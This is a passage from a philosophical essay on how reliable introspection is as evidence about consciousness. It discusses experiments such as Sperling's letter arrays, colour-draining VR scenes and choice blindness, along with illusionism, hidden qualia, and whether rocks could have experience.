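Someone could avoid step 4 by saying that introspection changes the experience. Perhaps everyone's thinking is alike until they examine it, and then some people's thoughts gain an extra feel while other people's lose it. Everyone could then be right about what they find. Schwitzgebel answers that we would then learn little from introspection about the experiences we have the rest of the time. It would also mean that those who changed their minds about the desk were right both times but failed to notice that their experience had changed.

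Bayne accepts that the philosophers' experiences probably don't differ so much, but suspects their dispute is largely verbal. Some of them may call something an "experience" only if it resembles seeing, hearing or feeling, while others use the word more broadly. They could then agree about what happens when they think and still vote differently. The surveys in which people disagreed about whether an unfelt pain is a pain make this more believable, since people evidently use words for experience in different ways. The dispute about the desk is harder to explain this way, because "sharp" and "blurred" are ordinary words and the people who changed their minds said they had been mistaken.

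### Whether we know a tomato better than how it looks

Schwitzgebel thinks we know the outside world better than our own minds, the reverse of what Descartes held. A tomato stays the same while you study it, but your experience of it changes with every blink and shift of attention. Schwitzgebel knows that his burrito contains cheese, but he can say little about its taste except that it is "cheesy", and he wonders whether he is partly inferring the taste from knowing the cheese is there. He thinks people are so confident about their experience because, unlike with burritos, nobody corrects them when they are wrong about it.

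How introspection compares with perception depends on which questions one asks. Both include easy questions, such as "Am I seeing something red?" and "Is there a tomato here?", and hard ones, such as "Does my thinking have its own experience?" and "How many seeds does this tomato have?" Schwitzgebel himself puts "I'm having a red experience" and "there's paper in my hands" on a par. He would say that the number of seeds is a detail, whereas people are unsure about the most basic features of their experience. That is a real difference if people who disagree about those features aren't just using words differently.

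He also grants that it is hard to be badly wrong about a vivid pain or a bright colour in the centre of one's vision, but he says that judging introspection only by these cases "rigs the game". Bayne replies that judging it only by the hard cases would rig the game equally. Until someone explains why some cases are easy and others hard, we can't generalize from either group to introspection as a whole.

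### Draining the colour from a scene

All of this is difficult to test in a laboratory. Mckilliam writes in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* that many people suppose the obstacles to detecting errors about experience are hard or even impossible to overcome. An experimenter can't compare a report directly with the experience, but she can compare it with something she controls, such as the picture on a screen.

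In *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020) gave 160 people virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes. Each person saw five lifelike scenes, such as a symphony rehearsal, for 20 seconds each, with no task except to explore. One scene stayed in full colour for 7 seconds. Over the next 5 seconds, the colour drained from everything outside a circle that followed the person's gaze, and for the last 8 seconds the surroundings were entirely grey. The researchers then immediately asked questions to find out whether the person had noticed.

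They used four sizes of circle, with 40 people for each.

| Radius of the coloured circle | People who didn't notice |
|---|---|
| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
| 32.5° | 83% |

At arm's length, a circle with a radius of 10° measures about 10 centimetres from centre to edge and covers less than 5% of the visual field. Nearly a third of the people who saw colour only inside a circle this size missed the loss of colour everywhere else. When the researchers told participants about the effect and showed it to them again, they could all see the grey surroundings clearly, so their eyes were capable of detecting the change. They were astonished to have missed it.

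In a second experiment, 20 people knew about the effect and watched for it. The researchers made the coloured circle larger or smaller after each trial to find the size at which people detected the change half the time. At that size, the circle had a radius of about 37.5° and covered less than a third of the visual field. Attention makes a large difference, but even people who were trying to notice the loss of colour near the edges often missed it.

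Cohen and colleagues conclude that our sense of a richly coloured visual world is largely incorrect. But like the videos of slow colour change, their experiment tests what people know about the scene, not what they know about their experience. Perhaps the edges of their experience had turned grey and they didn't notice. Or perhaps their brains supplied the missing colour, and they were right about how things looked to them but wrong about the scene. Robertson herself told Medical Xpress (2020) that the brain probably fills in much of what we perceive.

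In a small follow-up, *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026) tested whether memory supplies the colour. Twelve people studied five virtual scenes. Later, half of them saw a familiar part of a scene just before turning their heads towards the part next to it, and the other half saw a plain grey image first. On the final trial, everything outside a central circle was grey. The group shown the familiar image noticed the loss of colour on 33% of trials, and the other group noticed it on none.

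Zivsak and colleagues call the difference significant, but if each person had only one such trial, two of the six people with the familiar image noticed the missing colour and nobody in the other group did. If the familiar image had no effect, the only two people to notice would still both be in that group about 23% of the time. The direction of the result is also surprising, because if memory simply filled in the missing colour, people with the familiar image should have noticed its absence less often. Perhaps the familiar image made them expect colour, so they noticed when it was missing.

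### The photograph they didn't choose

In 2005 the cognitive scientists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On a few trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People detected at most about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. Johansson and Hall called this "choice blindness".

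The experiment tests whether people know what caused their choice and remember which face they chose. Someone who says "I chose her because of the earrings" is wrong about the cause, since he chose the woman without earrings. But he may be right about how the photograph in his hand looks to him and about liking the earrings now. Like the socks experiment, choice blindness is therefore good evidence that people invent reasons without realising it, but not that they misdescribe their current experience. It should make us wary of people's explanations of why rocks seem mindless to them.

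### Confidence about things barely seen

People did much better in an experiment that Megan Peters and Hakwan Lau published in 2015. Peters and Lau briefly flashed a striped patch that tilted left or right, and made it very hard to see by "masking" it with other patterns. On each trial participants guessed the tilt twice, but the patch appeared for only one of the guesses. They then said which guess they were more confident about.

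Peters and Lau found no evidence that people could perceive the patch without any awareness of it. If they could, they would guess its tilt better than chance but be no more confident in that guess than in their guess when there was no patch. Participants' confidence was close to that of an ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of the same information.

This tests how well people judge their own accuracy about a stimulus. A person could be excellent at that and still have no idea whether her thinking involves more than images. But confidence may be closely connected with experience. Morales reports in *Introspection Is Signal Detection* that people give almost identical answers when researchers ask how visible the stimulus was instead of how confident they are.

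Morales also cites experiments in which introspection was less accurate. In 2014 Stephen Fleming and colleagues studied patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The patients did a visual task as well as other people but were about 50% worse at judging their own performance. Other researchers have designed pairs of images that people identify equally accurately, but with more confidence for the image that has more overall energy and so looks more intense. So confidence can be nearly ideal for one kind of image and misleading for another.

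### Why strong pains are easier to judge than faint ones

Morales proposes an explanation of why introspection succeeds in some cases and fails in others. He adapts signal detection theory, which engineers first used to assess radar and psychologists later applied to perception. A radar operator has to decide whether a flicker on the screen is a plane or noise. Morales thinks a person who asks herself whether she is in pain has a similar problem. Pain produces an internal signal, which is usually stronger when the pain is stronger. But the signal varies randomly, and some signal is present even when she has no pain.

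Two quantities determine how well she does. Her *sensitivity* is the distance between the average signal with pain and the average signal without it, measured in units of the random variation:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{pain}} - \mu_{\text{no pain}}}{\sigma}.$$

Her *criterion* is the level that the signal must exceed before she judges that she is in pain.

Suppose the signal averages 0 with no pain, 1 with a mild toothache and 4 with a severe one, and varies around each average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Her sensitivity is then 1 for the mild toothache and 4 for the severe one. The table shows the chance that she judges herself to be in pain.

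| Criterion | Severe toothache | Mild toothache | No pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 69% | 31% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 50% | 16% |
| 2 | 98% | 16% | 2% |

With a criterion of 1, she misses half of her mild toothaches and almost none of her severe ones. If she knows that painkillers take hours to work, she may lower her criterion to 0.5. She then notices more mild toothaches but also more often thinks she has one when she doesn't. If mild toothache and no pain are equally common, she can be right at most 69% of the time, whatever her criterion. With severe toothache instead of mild, a criterion of 2 makes her right 98% of the time.

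This also affects how much she learns from finding no pain. Suppose she starts at even odds between having a toothache and having no pain, uses a criterion of 1, and judges that she has no pain. If the possible toothache was mild, she should still think there is a 37% chance that she has it, compared with only about 0.2% if it was severe. Examples of people missing their own experiences are therefore more likely to be found among faint experiences than intense ones.

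Morales offers a framework with invented numbers, not measurements. The framework also assumes that a person can have a pain without being able to tell. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker thought it was nonsense to suppose that someone could be in extreme pain and unaware of it. Morales replies that we can't settle this by asking whether it seems possible, because people who make an introspective mistake usually won't notice it by introspecting.

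Morales gives an example of the opposite mistake. Some frightened dental patients report intense pain even under a strong local anaesthetic, or in a tooth that no longer has a nerve. He thinks they can't be in pain and must be mistaking fear and vibration for it. But he accepts that people can feel intense pain in a limb they no longer have. If pain doesn't require a limb, it isn't obvious that it requires a nerve in the tooth, so the patients may be right.

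### Whether introspection is to blame

In *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, Declan Smithies grants for the sake of argument that introspective judgements are often wrong, but denies that this refutes a broadly Cartesian view of knowledge. He discusses a person at an initiation ceremony who sees a red-hot poker and then believes he feels burning heat when an ice cube touches his neck.

Smithies contrasts this with an ordinary visual illusion. When a straight stick in water looks bent, a person's evidence is misleading, so he can be justified in believing something false. Smithies calls this a "brute error". The man with the ice cube has good evidence, the cold sensation, but fails to base his belief on it, which Smithies calls a "basing error". Smithies thinks all Schwitzgebel's examples are basing errors. In his view, having an experience justifies a person in believing that he has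 it, so introspective evidence is never misleading, even though people often fail to use it properly.

If Smithies is right, introspection still differs from perception in an important way, but the difference doesn't make anyone's reports more accurate. On his view, if you constantly feel your feet in your shoes, you have justification to believe that you do, but you may be unable to use it, and by ordinary standards it may be most reasonable to suspend judgement. Your having that justification doesn't help a researcher decide whether to believe your report.

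One can also defend introspection by attributing its errors to faults that affect judgement in general. The man at the ceremony made his mistake because of what he expected, just as people who expect a burglar mistake shadows for faces. The people at their desks generalised from a biased sample of glances, like someone who thinks buses are always full because he only travels at rush hour. On Morales's model, too, a badly placed criterion causes the same errors in introspection as in perception or memory.

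This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks introspection is uniquely bad. But an error with a familiar cause still makes a report false, and errors of judgement may do more damage in introspection because other people can't easily point them out. The reply also doesn't cover every case, since the philosophers at Santa Cruz had a week to correct for haste and expectation and still disagreed.

### Severe pain and a sharp visual field

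People are confident in judgements about their current experience such as "I am in severe pain" and "My visual field is sharp throughout", but only the first of these holds up. The strength of an experience doesn't explain the difference on its own. A desk in bright sunlight produces a strong visual experience, but people seem just as likely to overestimate how much of it looks sharp.

Bayne suggests that an introspective judgement is more secure when a judgement about the world supports it. He calls introspective judgements with this support "scaffolded". If you judge that you are experiencing a red tomato, you would usually also judge that there is a red tomato in front of you, and you can check each judgement against the other. This helps explain why people describe what they see more reliably than what they imagine. But the idea gives the wrong result in two cases. A person with a phantom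 limb can be sure he is in pain while knowing that there is no injured limb. The person at the desk correctly judges that the whole desk is full of detail, and this probably encourages her mistake about how much of the detail she experiences at once.

The more important difference is probably how a person reaches each judgement. She only has to notice one strong feeling to tell that she is in severe pain, but to tell whether her visual field is sharp throughout, she has to compare many places at the same moment. The usual way to check one of those places is to move her eyes to it, which makes it sharp. People also change their minds about the visual field when they try a different way of checking, which they rarely do about severe pain.

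By the same standard, "I see something bright red in front of me" is about as secure as the judgement about severe pain. "I feel no anger" and "I feel nothing in my feet" are much less secure, because a person could easily miss a faint feeling. A person in severe pain can still be wrong about exactly where the pain is, or whether it is throbbing or stabbing.

The judgement "I am having some experience" requires even less than the judgement about pain. The man with the ice cube on his neck was wrong about what he felt, but he would have been right that he felt something.

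## Whether imprecise introspection hides experience or invents it

A person who describes her experience badly may be leaving some of it out, as people do if they constantly feel their feet in their shoes without noticing. She may also be describing experience she doesn't have. Or she may be right that she is having an experience but wrong about how it feels, like the man who mistook an ice cube for a red-hot poker.

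Signer's objection depends on introspection leaving things out, and it would be much more persuasive if people had whole experiences that their self-models missed. If introspection mainly exaggerates, its errors don't support his objection.

### Twelve letters in a twentieth of a second

When people glimpse a card of letters, they often insist that they saw more than they can remember. Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, set out to test this. He showed five trained observers cards of letters for 50 milliseconds, usually too briefly for their eyes to move. When he asked them to write down every letter, they got about 4.3 right on average, even when the card had many more. They did no better when they saw a card for half a second instead of 15 milliseconds, so the limit seemed to be their memory rather than their eyesight.

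Sperling then asked observers to write down only one row of the card, which he indicated with a tone after the letters had disappeared. He compared this to a school exam, where a student who answers nearly all the questions correctly without knowing them in advance probably knows nearly all of the course.

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access*, reports that with three rows of four letters, observers can name three or four letters from whichever row the tone picks out. If the average is 3.5, and they can't predict the row, then about 3.5 letters must be available from each:

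$$3 \times 3.5 = 10.5.$$

So about 10.5 of the 12 letters are available just after the card disappears, although the observers can write down only three or four from the whole card.

Block concludes that people are conscious of more than they can access, meaning more than they can make available for thinking and reporting. He calls this "overflow". He thinks the observers consciously see almost all the letters, clearly enough to tell one from another, but can access only a few. He doesn't claim that any particular letter is inaccessible, and compares this to a lottery, which any entrant could win even though not all of them can.

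### What was conscious before the tone

Everyone in this dispute accepts that the observers' brains held information about most of the letters when the tone sounded. They disagree about whether that information was conscious. Cohen and Dennett, in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function*, think the brain stored most of the letters unconsciously until the tone drew attention to one row. In their view, the observers were until then conscious of the few letters they were attending to, and that there were others they couldn't identify.

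An experiment on reading suggests how this could be. The researchers replaced every word on a page with Xs, except the one the reader was looking at, and readers didn't notice. But they noticed at once if the surrounding text was missing. Cohen and Dennett infer that readers are aware that there is other text on the page but not of which letters it contains.

Block finds it hard to understand what it would be like to see a grid of letters that look like no letters in particular. He also doubts that unconscious memory is good enough to do what his critics require. In experiments at the University of Amsterdam, people saw eight rectangles for a quarter of a second and later had to say whether a particular one had turned. They could keep track of about four if they learned which one only when the second display appeared, but seven if a cue pointed to it one second after the first display had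 gone, and five if the cue came after four seconds. By contrast, Soto and colleagues tested people who said they had seen nothing of a faint striped grid, and these people correctly compared its tilt with that of a second grid only slightly more than 55% of the time, where chance was 50%.

This comparison favours Block, but not strongly. Soto and colleagues masked the grid to make it very hard to see, whereas the rectangles were in plain view. Unconscious memory might be much better for something in plain view.

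Block's other main evidence is that the observers say they saw all the letters. But people at their desks also say they see a wide area in sharp detail, and many change their minds after the exercise with the playing card. Block therefore has to trust introspection about how much people see, while holding that they can't report most of what they see. A blog post, *Sid Kouider on Partial Awareness*, also argues that if observers can report that they saw all the letters, they must have at least partial access to them, so their reports aren't good evidence of experience without access.

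In *Perception and Iconic Memory*, the philosopher Ian Phillips points out that Block can add up the rows to get 10.5 letters only if the observers' experience of the card is the same whichever row the tone picks out. Similarly, a cook who can serve whichever of three dishes a customer orders hasn't necessarily cooked all three. In colour phi, the green flash affects how people remember the movement before it. The tone, which comes after the card, could likewise lead to a detailed experience of only the row it picks out.

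Gross and Flombaum, in *Does Perceptual Consciousness Overflow Cognitive Access?*, also reinterpret these experiments and conclude that they don't support Block. Both sides expect observers to do well on any single row, so observers' success hardly helps us choose between the two views.

### A noise that people notice when it stops

Someone working near a fridge may notice its hum only when it stops, and then feel that she had been hearing it all along. Amir, Assaf and colleagues (2023), in *Experiencing without knowing?*, turned this into an experiment. Each participant heard 48 mixtures of sounds, such as a cat, a siren and a tone. Two-thirds of the mixtures also included a quiet hiss, and there were six slightly different hisses. A trial with a hiss went as follows:

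1. The other sounds stopped one by one while the participant answered questions such as "Do you hear cats?"
2. When only the hiss remained, she said whether she could hear anything.
3. The hiss stopped, and she said whether she had noticed a change.
4. She listened to two hisses and chose the one that had been playing.

The table shows how often each combination of answers occurred among all 103 participants, and how often people then chose the right hiss. The figures for correct choices are converted from estimates in the study's statistical model. Guessing would give 50%.

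| What the participant said | Share of trials with a hiss | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Heard the hiss and noticed it stop | 68% | about 82% |
| Heard nothing, but noticed the hiss stop | 12% | about 71% |
| Heard nothing and noticed no change | 20% | about 54% |

The people in the middle row could often recognise a hiss that they had just denied hearing. They had been trying to hear it, so they weren't just absorbed in something else. Amir and colleagues think they experienced the hiss without having access to it.

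The alternative is that their brains processed the hiss unconsciously. Amir and colleagues answer that people who noticed no change were played the same sounds, so their unconscious processing should have been the same, yet they did no better than chance. But a brain doesn't respond identically to the same sound every time. A stronger unconscious response could make a person more likely both to notice the hiss stopping and to choose the right hiss afterwards, even if she didn't experience the hiss while it played.

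She may also have heard the hiss faintly and said no because she wasn't sure, as someone with a high criterion would on Morales's model. People who denied hearing the hiss were slightly less confident if they then noticed it stop (3.88 on a five-point scale) than if they noticed nothing (4.19). We would expect this if some of them had heard the hiss faintly, and so had some access to it all along.

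The statistics are also fragile. Amir and colleagues excluded 63 of the 103 participants, nearly all because there were fewer than four times when they denied hearing the hiss and then noticed it stop. The comparison with people who noticed no change included only 20 participants, and its p-value was 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

A second experiment tested whether participants could have worked out what the hiss was like just from hearing it end. Forty people heard only the last 30 to 50 milliseconds of a hiss. Even when they said they had heard it, they chose correctly only about 53% to 58% of the time. The ending alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 71%. But the brain had much longer to process the hiss in the original experiment, so the result doesn't rule out unconscious processing.

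Amir and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to rule out unconscious processing of the hiss, because nobody has an agreed way to tell an experience without access from an unconscious process. The usual evidence that someone had an experience is that she reports it, which she can't do without access. Phillips calls the problem severe in *The Methodological Puzzle of Phenomenal Consciousness*. The experiment is some evidence for overflow, but any overflow was brief, because the participants realised as soon as the hiss stopped that they had been hearing it.

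### Experience that introspection never reaches

Philosophers use the word "qualia" for the felt qualities of experience, such as the painfulness of a stubbed toe. In *Hidden Qualia*, Shiller argues that people may have qualia they could never detect by introspection, even though these would be as vivid as any others and part of what it is like to be those people. He starts from two popular assumptions: that qualia are real, and that they neither consist in nor depend on a person's beliefs about her own experience. Illusionists would reject the first, and philosophers who think that being in pain partly consists in being aware that one is in pain would reject the second.

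Shiller gives several reasons to think that hidden qualia are possible. Many people believe that animals have experiences but can't form beliefs about them, which would mean that those experiences are hidden from the animals that have them. He also argues that some experiences take a little effort to notice, such as the sound of air conditioning during a good lecture, and others take a lot. He thinks it would be arbitrary to say that experience becomes impossible at some degree of difficulty, so an experience that nobody could notice should be possible too. This argument is less convincing, because the end of a scale can differ in kind from everything before it. For example, a shop could cut its hours to ten minutes a week and still be a shop, but it would arguably stop being one if it never opened.

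Shiller then argues that people probably do have hidden qualia. Our eyes can't see ultraviolet light because our ancestors could manage without it. A brain also needs special machinery to form beliefs about its own states, so we should expect that machinery to cover only the states that were worth knowing about. He suggests five kinds of experience it might miss:

- The cerebellum takes in information about the limbs and uses it to guide movement. Its neurons work much like those of the cortex but have few connections to the parts of the brain involved in introspection.
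- The two halves of the cortex process much of the same information, so each might produce its own copy of an experience.
- Neurons sometimes fire at random, which might produce something like the crackle on a radio.
- The brain stays active in deep sleep, when people may be unable to introspect or remember.
- Some feelings might be present all the time, so noticing them would never have been useful.

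If each of the five kinds of experience had an independent 20% chance of existing, the chance that people have at least one would be $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. Shiller gives no figures, but he argues this way and assumes that the possibilities are independent, which they may not be. Suppose there is an 80% chance that all experience requires a connection to the systems for attention and memory, and that this would rule out all five kinds. If experience doesn't require it, suppose all five exist. Each kind still has a 20% chance of existing, but the chance that people have at least one is now also 20%. Someone who is unsure whether experience needs such a connection can't become much surer just by listing more places where unconnected experience might occur.

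Shiller is more convincing when he argues that nobody can rule out hidden qualia by introspection. He adapts an argument by the philosopher Ernest Sosa, using a grid of grey dots. If you glance at the grid, you aren't justified in believing that none of the dots is a particular shade of grey until you've looked carefully at each one. You can't do that with hidden qualia, because attention doesn't reach them.

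Cohen and Dennett think this makes such claims unscientific. They imagine that surgeons disconnect the colour-processing areas of a woman's visual cortex from the rest of her brain, without changing the activity in those areas. When she looks at a red apple, she sincerely says that she sees no colour. If that shade of red used to excite her, it no longer does. On theories that separate experience from access, she is still experiencing red. They ask what could count against these theories if her denial doesn't.

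They don't require anyone to speak or move. On their view, a completely paralysed patient can still be conscious, since he can attend to what he hears and could act on it if his muscles worked. The isolated colour area can't do either of these things.

Their objection is strong against anyone who claims to *know* that the colour area is conscious. It is weaker against Shiller, who says only that we shouldn't rule out hidden qualia. If no experiment could detect an experience, none could show that it is absent.

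### Illusionism and the meta-problem

Frankish thinks introspection misleads us in the opposite direction, by making it seem that an experience has a feel separate from its effects on the mind. Graziano's attention schema theory is one account of how a brain might misdescribe itself this way. In *The Abolition of Phenomena*, Balog (2023) attacks illusionism and describes its strong form as the view that there is nothing it is like, in the usual sense, to feel sad or to smell lavender.

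Illusionists therefore have to explain why people believe so firmly in something that isn't there. Chalmers, in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, describes a more general version of this task, the problem of explaining why people think that consciousness is hard to explain. He calls it the "meta-problem". Saying "I can't see how consciousness could be physical" is a piece of behaviour, so it should be possible in principle to explain it by mechanisms in the brain, as with any other behaviour. Chalmers isn't an illusionist, but he thinks the best arguments for illusionism depend on finding such an explanation. One of them runs roughly like this:

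1. Some explanation of our beliefs about consciousness is correct and independent of consciousness.
2. If our beliefs have an explanation like that, they aren't justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness aren't justified.

The illusionist argument has the same form as the debunking argument about rocks. Illusionists say that we would seem conscious to ourselves whether or not we had phenomenal consciousness, just as rocks would seem mindless to us whether or not they were conscious. Anyone who uses the debunking argument against Kennaway needs a reason not to use it against their own belief that they are conscious.

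One possible reason is that an explanation can leave out a word and still involve what the word refers to. A physicist could explain why a kettle whistles by describing the water's molecules, without mentioning boiling. The whistle still depends on the boiling, because boiling consists in what those molecules are doing. If experience consists in brain processes, then explaining our beliefs by those processes doesn't make the beliefs independent of experience.

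This answer is harder for Chalmers, who suspects that consciousness is more than brain processes. He suggests that consciousness may play a role in the mechanisms that produce our reports about it, or that those mechanisms may be its basis. He has also written that he would be an illusionist if he were a materialist, because he finds illusionism more appealing than most other materialist views.

Chalmers proposed testing a theory of consciousness by whether its explanation of why people are conscious fits with the explanation of why they say they are. Signer's theory does badly on this test. If consciousness is existence, people are conscious because they exist, but they talk about consciousness because of how their brains work. Rocks exist just as much as people do but don't talk about consciousness. Signer can answer that experience doesn't need a brain but talking about it does. That is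 consistent, but people would then say they are conscious for reasons that have nothing to do with what makes them conscious.

If Frankish is right, the symmetry objection fails because it assumes that Kennaway has experience. People's descriptions of their phenomenal consciousness would be inaccurate because they have none, so we would have no example of experience going unnoticed. Rocks wouldn't have any phenomenal consciousness either. A person who defends conscious rocks by attacking introspection could therefore end up having to deny that humans are conscious.

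An illusionist doesn't have to go as far as Frankish. They could think that people exaggerate how much detail they experience, as people seem to do at their desks, and still believe that people experience something. Evidence of exaggeration makes illusionism slightly easier to believe, because it shows that sincere and careful people can be wrong about their experience for years. But believing that a blurred area is sharp is a much smaller mistake than believing in a kind of thing that doesn't exist.

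### Being certain that there is something

Goff and Chalmers think nobody could make the larger mistake. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, quotes Goff's remark that "all there is to a feeling is how it feels", so that anyone who feels a pain knows how it feels. Chalmers holds that nobody can have an experience without being in "some sort of intimate epistemic relation" to it, which philosophers call "acquaintance". We know about the apple because light from it affects our eyes, and this process can go wrong, but on this view a person knows her pain directly.

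Introspection can go wrong, as the evidence shows it does, even if we are acquainted with our experiences. According to Chalmers, as Shiller explains, only a special kind of belief is immune to error, one that contains the experience it is about. If the man at the initiation ceremony had thought "I am having *this*" while attending to the feeling on his neck, he couldn't have been wrong. He went wrong when he classified the feeling as burning heat. A person can make the same sort of mistake when she names her emotion, counts the speckles on a hen she is picturing, or says how long ago red turned into blue.

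This is the most natural way to understand the ice cube, and it fits many other errors. It gives Signer some of what he wants, since we can then be certain from introspection that there is experience, even though introspection is unreliable about its details. But Chalmers also thinks that acquaintance doesn't protect beliefs about what we are *not* experiencing. A belief can't contain a pain that is absent, so "I feel nothing in my feet" could be false even if "I am having this" couldn't be.

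Illusionists reply that we would be just as certain if we were wrong. In a 2018 exchange with the philosopher Galen Strawson, quoted in the forum thread *What is Dennett's point against Strawson?*, Dennett said that consciousness seems to many people to involve direct acquaintance with qualia, but that this is "a philosopher's illusion". Suppose an engineer builds a robot whose self-model represents it as having an inner feel that it knows directly. If asked whether it might be mistaken, the robot will consult the model and answer that it can't be. Chalmers himself argued in 1987 that almost any intelligent machine would say it was conscious and be puzzled about it.

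If a conscious machine and an unconscious one would both say they are completely certain that they are conscious, hearing a machine say so has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it isn't evidence either way. Goff and Chalmers could accept this and say that a person's evidence is the pain itself, which the unconscious machine doesn't have, rather than her statement about it. The illusionist will say that the unconscious machine would make that reply too. That's true, but it doesn't prove that the person is in the machine's position, just as the fact that a dreamer may insist he is awake doesn't prove that everyone who insists on it is dreaming.

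A common objection to illusionism is that an illusion is already an experience, so consciousness can't be an illusion. When a straight stick looks bent, it does look that way to someone. Illusionists have to say that "seeming to have an experience" means something else, such as being disposed to judge that one has it. Many people find this impossible to accept. Kammerer, in *Can you believe it?*, treats it as a problem in its own right that illusionism about consciousness is so much harder to believe than other claims that something is an illusion. A good answer would explain the resistance without assuming that consciousness exists. Until somebody has such an answer, the resistance remains a reason to doubt illusionism.

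White argues in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier* that studying what people say won't settle this, because each of the main positions on consciousness has its own explanation of why people find consciousness puzzling, and we can't tell which explanation is right without already assuming one of the positions. That seems correct about the bare statement "I am conscious", which proponents of every position predict people will make. It is less clearly true of particular errors, since we can at least learn from them whether people tend to miss details or add them.

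### From a brain to a rock

The evidence about humans points in several directions, and most of it has more than one explanation.

| Evidence | What it favours | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Observers can name the letters in any row | Unnoticed experience, slightly | The brain stored the letters unconsciously |
| People recognise a hiss they denied hearing | Unnoticed experience, slightly | They processed it unconsciously or half heard it |
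| People decide that their desks never looked sharp all over | Less experience than people report | The exercise talked them out of a correct belief |
| People miss the loss of colour at the edges of a scene | Less experience than people report | Their brains filled in the colour |
| A man takes cold for burning heat | Real experience, wrongly described | He has a false belief and no phenomenal experience |
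| People are certain that they are conscious | Nothing | All sides predict it |

Only the letters and the hiss could help Signer, and in both cases participants nearly had access to the experience, whereas a rock has no access of any kind to its own states. Participants could have reported any letter if the tone had picked out its row, and they realised they had heard the hiss once it stopped. The blog post *Cognitive Access* (2011) notes that Block himself thinks consciousness overflows the kind of access we use for thinking and reporting, but not every kind. He has suggested that a person has some simpler access to her experience even then.

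A theory can stop requiring access and still have a principled reason to exclude rocks. As Cohen and Dennett describe the theory held by Block and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, an experience of seeing occurs when signals pass back and forth between visual areas of the brain, whether or not they reach the areas involved in reporting. Rocks have no brain, so this theory excludes them as firmly as a requirement for access would.

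Shiller's hidden qualia are further from anything that people report, but he too relies on similarities. The cerebellum is a candidate for hidden qualia because it has neurons like the cortex's and uses sensory information to guide the body. He thinks the case for experience there is about as strong as the case for experience in simple vertebrates. Deep sleep is a candidate because the same neurons are still active. A rock has no neurons or sensory information, so these arguments don't apply to it. Open Philanthropy (2017) interviewed Shiller for an investigation into which beings deserve moral concern. Hidden qualia could well matter for that question because they would weaken the inference from "it can't tell that it has experiences" to "it has none", which affects fish and insects much more than rocks.

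Proof of overflow would add little support for the view that rocks have experience. Suppose someone is 60% confident that experience requires access. She is 39% confident that it requires a brain, or something that works like one, but not access, and 1% confident that everything has experience, including rocks. If an experiment then proves that people have experiences without access, the first view is false, and the other two keep their proportions of 39 to 1. Her confidence that rocks have experience rises from 1% to 2.5%, and the other 97.5% goes to the view that experience requires something like a brain.

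No experiment has proved this. Suppose the actual results are twice as likely if experience doesn't require access as they are if it does. Her confidence that rocks have experience would then rise only to about 1.4%.

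## Whether the human case can be corrected as a baseline

A kitchen scale that reads 20 grams too high is still useful if the cook knows to subtract the error. To find the error, she has to weigh something whose weight she already knows. If people could check introspection similarly, its faults would matter much less, and their own experience could still serve as a baseline for judging other things.

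### Galileo's telescope

When Galileo reported mountains on the Moon, his opponents could ask whether the telescope had produced them. The philosopher Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, thought the right answer was to point the telescope at things of known size, shape and colour and see how it distorted them. He argued that philosophers can't calibrate their intuitions like this. As Irikefe explains in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, Cummins placed four conditions on the known answers that such a test would need:

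- They must concern the same subject as the intuitions.
- They must not come from the intuitions under test.
- They must not come from another source that needs calibrating itself.
- They must not be limited to cases on which everyone already agrees.

Cummins thought that only a fully worked-out theory of the subject could provide such answers, and anyone who had that theory would no longer need the intuitions.

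The intuition that rocks have no experience fails this test. Nobody has an independent way to check whether rocks have experience, and Aaronson's clear cases can't provide one, because they are clear only in that nearly everyone shares the same intuition about them. Introspection has a similar problem. A psychologist can compare a person's report with her behaviour or brain activity, but those measurements count as evidence about experience only because people have found, by introspection, that they go with experience.

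Irikefe thinks the conditions are too strict, because eyesight would fail them too. An optician who tests your vision with a chart relies on his own vision. If somebody tested his, that person relied on her own, and so on back to someone whose vision nobody had tested. Yet people plainly learn about the world by seeing it. The philosopher Brian Weatherson replied to such comparisons that we can check sight against touch, whereas intuitions don't divide into kinds that could check one another. Irikefe answers that touch needs calibrating as well.

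Irikefe is right that Cummins's conditions exclude too much, but Weatherson's point still applies to rocks. When a stick looks bent in water, a person can feel that it is straight, but if a rock seems mindless to her, she has no other sense to check that with.

According to the philosopher Edouard Machery, Galileo calibrated his telescope on towers and other objects on Earth, but an opponent named Martin Horky could still object that it might work differently on the sky. The same objection applies to trusting mindreading about rocks because it works on friends. Astronomers could later compare Galileo's observations with those from better instruments, but nobody has found a better instrument for detecting experience in rocks.

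### Binoculars and pizza

Spener (2015), in *Calibrating Introspection*, suggests checking introspection by what it helps people do. A birdwatcher turns the focus wheel on her binoculars until the bird stops looking fuzzy. She does this reliably, and the natural explanation is that she can tell how things look to her. Someone in a restaurant chooses between a large and a small pizza by judging how hungry she feels. A person with too many errands notices her thoughts racing and slows them down.

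Spener thinks it is reasonable to accept an introspective judgement as knowledge when doing so helps explain an ability the person has, even if the person isn't using that ability at the time. Schwitzgebel claims that people are overconfident about their experience because nobody corrects them. Spener can reply that people discover their mistakes from results such as a half-eaten pizza. She compares introspection to a voice that tells you every morning whether your bus will be late. After the voice has been right for months, it would be reasonable to trust it over the radio.

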